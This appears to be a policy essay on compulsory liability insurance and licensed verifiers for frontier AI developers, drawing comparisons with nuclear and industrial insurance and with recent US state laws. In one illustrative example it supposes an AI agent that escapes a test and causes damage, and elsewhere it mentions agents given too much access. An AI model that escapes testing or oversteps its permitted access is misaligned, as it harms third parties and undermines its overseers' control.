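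Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often fail to make their customers safer. One reason is that competitors can benefit from an insurer's work. Suppose an insurer spends $5,000 on making a customer safer, which cuts expected claims by $4,000 a year. The insurer gains $3,000 if the customer stays for two years. If a rival wins the customer after one year by offering a lower premium, the first insurer loses $1,000 and the rival gets a safer customer without paying for the improvement.

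Trout adds several disappointing cases. Insurers of company directors often do little to monitor how those directors run their companies, and employment insurers tend to coach employers on avoiding lawsuits more than on treating workers fairly. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to make companies more careless, while cover for serious leaks and spills seems to make them more careful.

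The two sides disagree mainly about how often insurers succeed in preventing losses. Ben-Shahar and Logue don't claim that insurers always succeed, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be effective. Ben-Shahar and Logue are convincing about what insurers can do, and the fuel tank study supports them. But Abraham and Schwarcz seem closer to the truth about a competitive market of general insurers, which is what most companies that use AI face.

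### Conditions behind the successes and whether AI meets them

No single case had every condition in the table, but the stronger ones had several at once.

| Condition | Older example | Companies that use AI | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers can inspect what causes losses | Boilers, tanks, reactors | Partly, by testing the finished system | Only if the developer gives access |
| Effective precautions are known | Sprinklers, double-walled tanks | For some routine failures | Little agreement for the worst risks |
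| Price or cover depends on precautions | Tanks, reactors | In some specialist policies | Little public evidence |
| Customers can't easily go without cover | Tanks, reactors | Only when a client or contract requires it | No |
| Insurers keep or share the benefits of prevention | Factory mutuals, Underwriters Laboratories, ANI, NEIL | Mostly not, because insurers compete | No, because there is no mutual |
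| Regulators enforce a minimum standard | Boilers, tanks, reactors | In some industries and countries | Only to a limited extent |

Testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and safely, which they can't do with a nuclear plant. But the results can go out of date overnight, whereas a double-walled tank still resists corrosion after 20 years.

Some basic precautions may already be clear enough for insurers to require. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. They use the study to illustrate how hard AI is to secure, but it also suggests that access controls are an obvious first requirement for insurers to set. The 97 percent figure would mean more if it were compared with the rate among companies that had no breach, which may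 have lacked access controls just as often.

Insurers are therefore most likely to help with common failures at companies that use AI, such as agents with too much access or payments that nobody approves. Even there, they would have to check customers' controls and keep requiring them when a competitor offered cover without them. They may also find it hard to tell which requirements are worth losing customers over, because there is so little data on AI incidents.

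For frontier developers, the nuclear industry is the better comparison. Both industries have few companies, and an accident at one company could damage all the others. But reactor owners have to buy insurance, submit to inspections and answer to a regulator that can shut them down. Frontier developers' closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they share safety practices. Trout thinks the Forum has a very long way to go before it could play the same role. It does not inspect its members the way INPO inspects plants, and developers don't have to join it to buy insurance.

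## Proposals to make frontier developers buy insurance

American nuclear reactor owners must have liability insurance to run a plant. As of December 2026, no country or state appears to have a similar requirement for frontier AI developers. Governments require insurance for some uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, but not for training or releasing a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act requires liability insurance from the private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, but not from the companies that build them.

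### How a mandate can fail

If a legislature required every frontier developer to hold $1 billion of AI liability insurance and set no other conditions, a developer could comply without becoming any safer or much better able to pay its victims.

A law requiring insurance has to define who must buy it. California's 2025 transparency law puts its heaviest duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. An insurance law with the same test would exempt start-ups with a powerful model and little money, the developers least able to pay for a disaster. If the law instead covered every business that uses AI, insurers would have to assess a huge number of businesses and would probably rely on questionnaires.

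A loosely worded mandate also lets the insurer choose which harms to cover. A policy could cover copyright claims and wrong answers but exclude cyberattacks on power grids, the kind of disaster that justified the law. And if criminals use a model to shut down a hospital and a court decides that the developer was careful, the policy pays the patients nothing, whatever its limit.

The policy limit may be too low to change how much a developer spends on security. If the developer with $10 billion in assets and a possible $100 billion accident had a $1 billion policy, better security would save it $110 million a year instead of $100 million, which is still less than the $300 million the security costs.

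If the law accepts any insurer, the developer can use a pure captive, which insures only its owner, so no outside insurer loses money if the developer is careless. A developer could also look for the insurer that scrutinizes it least.

Someone has to check that the policy stays in force, because a developer could buy it in January and stop paying in June. A small fine for going uninsured would also weaken the requirement. If the premium is $100 million and the fine is $10 million, a developer saves $90 million by paying the fine.

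The hardest choice is what to do if no insurer will cover a developer. The government can stop the developer from going ahead, waive the requirement or provide the cover itself. A waiver is the easiest option, but it would exempt the developers that insurers consider most dangerous.

### Four designs

Trout prefers a "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate to a "broad, shallow and permissive" one. His mandate would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would bar pure captives. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would combine compulsory insurance with punitive damages for near misses. The European Parliament asked for compulsory cover in an October 2020 resolution. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for AI companies to carry insurance as nuclear operators do, so the last column of the table shows the American nuclear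 rules, which a literal version of his proposal would copy.

| | Trout | Weil | European Parliament | Nuclear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | A few major developers | Developers of systems that could cause a catastrophe | Operators of high-risk AI systems | Reactor owners |
| Harms | Catastrophes | Harm to others, plus punitive damages | Injury, property damage and some economic loss | Nuclear accidents |
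| Limit | High | Rises with the danger of the system | €2 million for injury, €1 million for other losses | $500 million per site, then about $15 billion shared by owners |
| Insurer | Ideally one specialist mutual | Private insurers | Private insurers | A pool of private insurers |
| Who checks safety | The insurer | The insurer | Mostly regulators, under other EU rules | Insurers, the industry's own inspectors and a federal regulator |
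| If private cover falls short | Developers form a mutual | The developer can't go ahead | No EU public fund | The government at first, later the other owners |

Trout wants a single insurer because it would keep the benefit of its own safety research and wouldn't lose customers to a laxer rival. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a mandate. But a monopolist can overcharge or become complacent. A mutual should overcharge less because its customers own it, but those customers could press it to be lenient with them.

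Weil's proposal is meant to make developers liable for the risk of disasters too large for any insurance policy to cover. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, for an average expected harm of $100 million a year. Those practices also cause a related small accident about once every ten years, such as an agent that escapes a test and does $5 million of damage. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages to each small accident, the developer faces an average of $100 million a year in added liability, matching the expected harm from the disaster, while it still exists to pay.

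The arithmetic is correct, but American law is an obstacle to such an award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 200 times the compensation. A court would also have to accept the 1-in-10,000 figure. California, where several of the leading developers are based, bars insurers from paying punitive damages, so the compulsory policy couldn't guarantee the $1 billion unless the state changed that rule.

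The European Parliament's plan would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, up to the limits in the table. Each limit applied to everyone hurt in one operation of one system, so if a single failure injured 100 people whose losses were €500,000 each, they would share €2 million and receive €20,000 each. That might be enough for accidents involving a delivery robot, but it would cover almost none of the losses from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The plan was in a resolution that had no legal force. The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive, which provided only for a review of whether compulsory insurance was needed, and then withdrew it.

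The nuclear rules are the only ones in the table that have ever been in force. Adopting them for AI would also mean adopting their liability cap, which would excuse a developer as rich as Anthropic from damages it could afford to pay.

### Insurers against hired auditors

Many policymakers prefer licensed auditors to compulsory insurance. In the usual scheme, the government sets safety goals and licenses private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer can lose its own capital if it misjudges a developer's risk.

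Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and suspects that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. If it refuses to certify the model, it may lose the developer's business to a competitor. If it certifies the model and the loss occurs, it may lose its licence, but it probably won't owe anyone $1 billion. An insurer covering the same model up to $1 billion would expect to lose $10 million, so it has good reason to examine the model closely.

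Developers choose and pay their insurers. An insurer might accept a $15 million premium and cover a model without asking for any changes. It also has no financial reason to care about harm above the policy limit. Firms can misjudge a rare disaster even when their own money is at stake. AIG sold protection on mortgage debt before 2008, earned fees for years, and then needed one of the largest government rescues in American history.

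Trout objects that verifiers are unnecessary because insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. Governments do know how to keep insurers solvent, but that does not mean an insurer can judge a frontier model. To do that, it would probably need to hire the same experts as a verifier.

Verifiers and insurers could work together, with the verifier inspecting developers and the insurer bearing the loss if the inspection was poor. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded a nonprofit to promote audits of frontier models, thinks insurers could push developers to hire auditors, according to Fortune (2026). Governments could also require verifiers to carry their own liability insurance, as the EU does for its certifiers, so that an insurer would lose money if a verifier was careless.

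### What the verifier laws protect

State lawmakers have so far chosen verifiers over insurance. A liability shield for verified companies would affect insurers because it would change what those companies owe in damages.

| | Connecticut | Ohio | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted in May 2026; pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 | Bill, with committee hearings in March 2026 | Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 |
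| Who approves verifiers | Consumer protection department, five at most | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers use one? | No | No | No |
| Effect in a lawsuit | Company can use verification as evidence in some private cases | Presumption against liability, which the victim can rebut | Audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |

Connecticut's protection for verified companies is narrow. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 5* (2026), a company can show a court its verification only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the specific risks the verifier checked. It can't use the verification against the state. It also loses the protection if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier demanded.

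Ohio's House Bill 628 goes furthest: according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, it would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for injury or property damage caused by a verified system. If this cut the chance that a court finds a deployer at fault from 30 to 10 percent, a deployer with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm would see its expected damages fall from $30,000 to $10,000 a year. The expected harm would still be $100,000 a year unless verification made accidents rarer. The deployer would need less insurance, and its insurer would have less reason to care about accidents.

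California nearly did something similar with an earlier version of SB 813, which presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops that presumption and says only that an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The governor signed this weaker version, although the AI Frontiers essay says SB 813 failed.

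Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the clause as a possible mitigating factor for the company. The clause could also help the victim if the audit found a fault that the company never fixed.

The law partly addresses the concern that developers pay the verifiers who assess them. A verifier may charge a developer market rates, but the payment terms can't depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, though it can still choose another verifier the next year.

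AB 1405, the companion law, makes auditors register and meet independence rules. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no liability protection. From 2029, only registered auditors can conduct audits needed to comply with California's AI laws. On 18 September the governor ordered the state to move faster and asked experts whether verifiers should work inside frontier companies. Their recommendations were due by 16 November.

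A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by noting that Boeing doesn't judge the safety of its planes alone. Boeing is an awkward example, because the aviation regulator had let the company's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed.

The nonprofit Fathom is behind many of these proposals. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the bill's source, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists a Fathom witness in favour. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom author claims to have developed the verifier model with colleagues. AI Frontiers instead credits the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball with the ideas and Fathom with turning them into model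 legislation.

CSIS also recommends that governments license verifiers, because verifiers would let insurers see how customers run their AI. Verifiers would therefore be useful even to supporters of compulsory insurance. These supporters have interests of their own. Trout, for example, works for AIUC. Fathom and AIUC both fund Brundage's nonprofit.

### Objections to compulsory cover

The most practical objection to a mandate is that nobody sells enough cover, since even specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million. Supporters can answer that a mandate creates a market, but private insurance for nuclear reactors has shrunk after inflation. Insurers could offer only $60 million for a reactor in 1957, worth about $700 million today, and owners now have to buy $500 million. The big increase in total cover came from making reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. A mandate for AI would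 probably have to start at a limit insurers can supply and get the rest from the developers themselves.

If the required limit starts low, developers may buy insurance mainly for show. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, warns that a developer could market its policy as proof of safety and choose controls that are easy to display over ones that reduce danger. The memo proposes making the developer bear part of each loss and giving the insurer a right to inspect. A law could also require developers to publish their policies' limits and exclusions, so that nobody mistakes a $50 million policy for protection against a $50 billion disaster.

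However, making insurance public attracts lawsuits. The memo cites a study of companies that had to disclose what they paid for directors' insurance. Courts then dismissed a larger share of the shareholder suits against them, which suggests that plaintiffs were bringing more weak cases. More lawsuits could also help people with good claims, who might otherwise face a small deployer that can't pay and find no lawyer willing to sue the developer.

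A mandate would also let insurers decide whether a model goes ahead. Withholding required insurance can have a large effect. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so in 2012 the United States and its European allies were able to cut Iran's oil exports sharply by blocking insurance for tankers that carried Iranian oil. CSIS accepts that giving such power to companies that voters can't remove is uncomfortable, but replies that legislation on new technology often arrives too late or never passes.

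An insurer's refusal to cover a developer would be useful information if the insurer had examined the model and found it dangerous, but much less useful if the insurer had no data or its reinsurer had excluded AI from every policy that year. A regulator could make insurers give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. It could also make them divide up the developers that none of them would choose to cover, as American states do with high-risk drivers. But then even the most careless developer could get cover, and the mandate would restrain that developer only through the price of its insurance.

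Fixed costs would hurt small developers most. If inspection and a minimum premium came to $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion would lose 0.2 percent of its money, while one with $50 million would lose 40 percent. Trout's proposal avoids much of this by covering only the major developers. Exempting smaller developers is sensible while dangerous models cost billions to train, but it would be a poor choice if a small company could copy those models cheaply. According to the memo, insurers would probably sort developers into crude groups at first, so safer companies would subsidize riskier ones.

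Legislators might treat an insurance mandate as a reason to do nothing else. Stetler presents his plan partly as a way to avoid "brittle regulation" and licensing that tries to predict danger. Trout points out that insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. But an insurer would lobby mainly about losses it might have to pay, and its premiums would not reflect extinction or most of the harm above the policy's limit. Only a government has a reason to set rules for those risks, and it would need the power to stop a model even when an insurer was willing to cover it.
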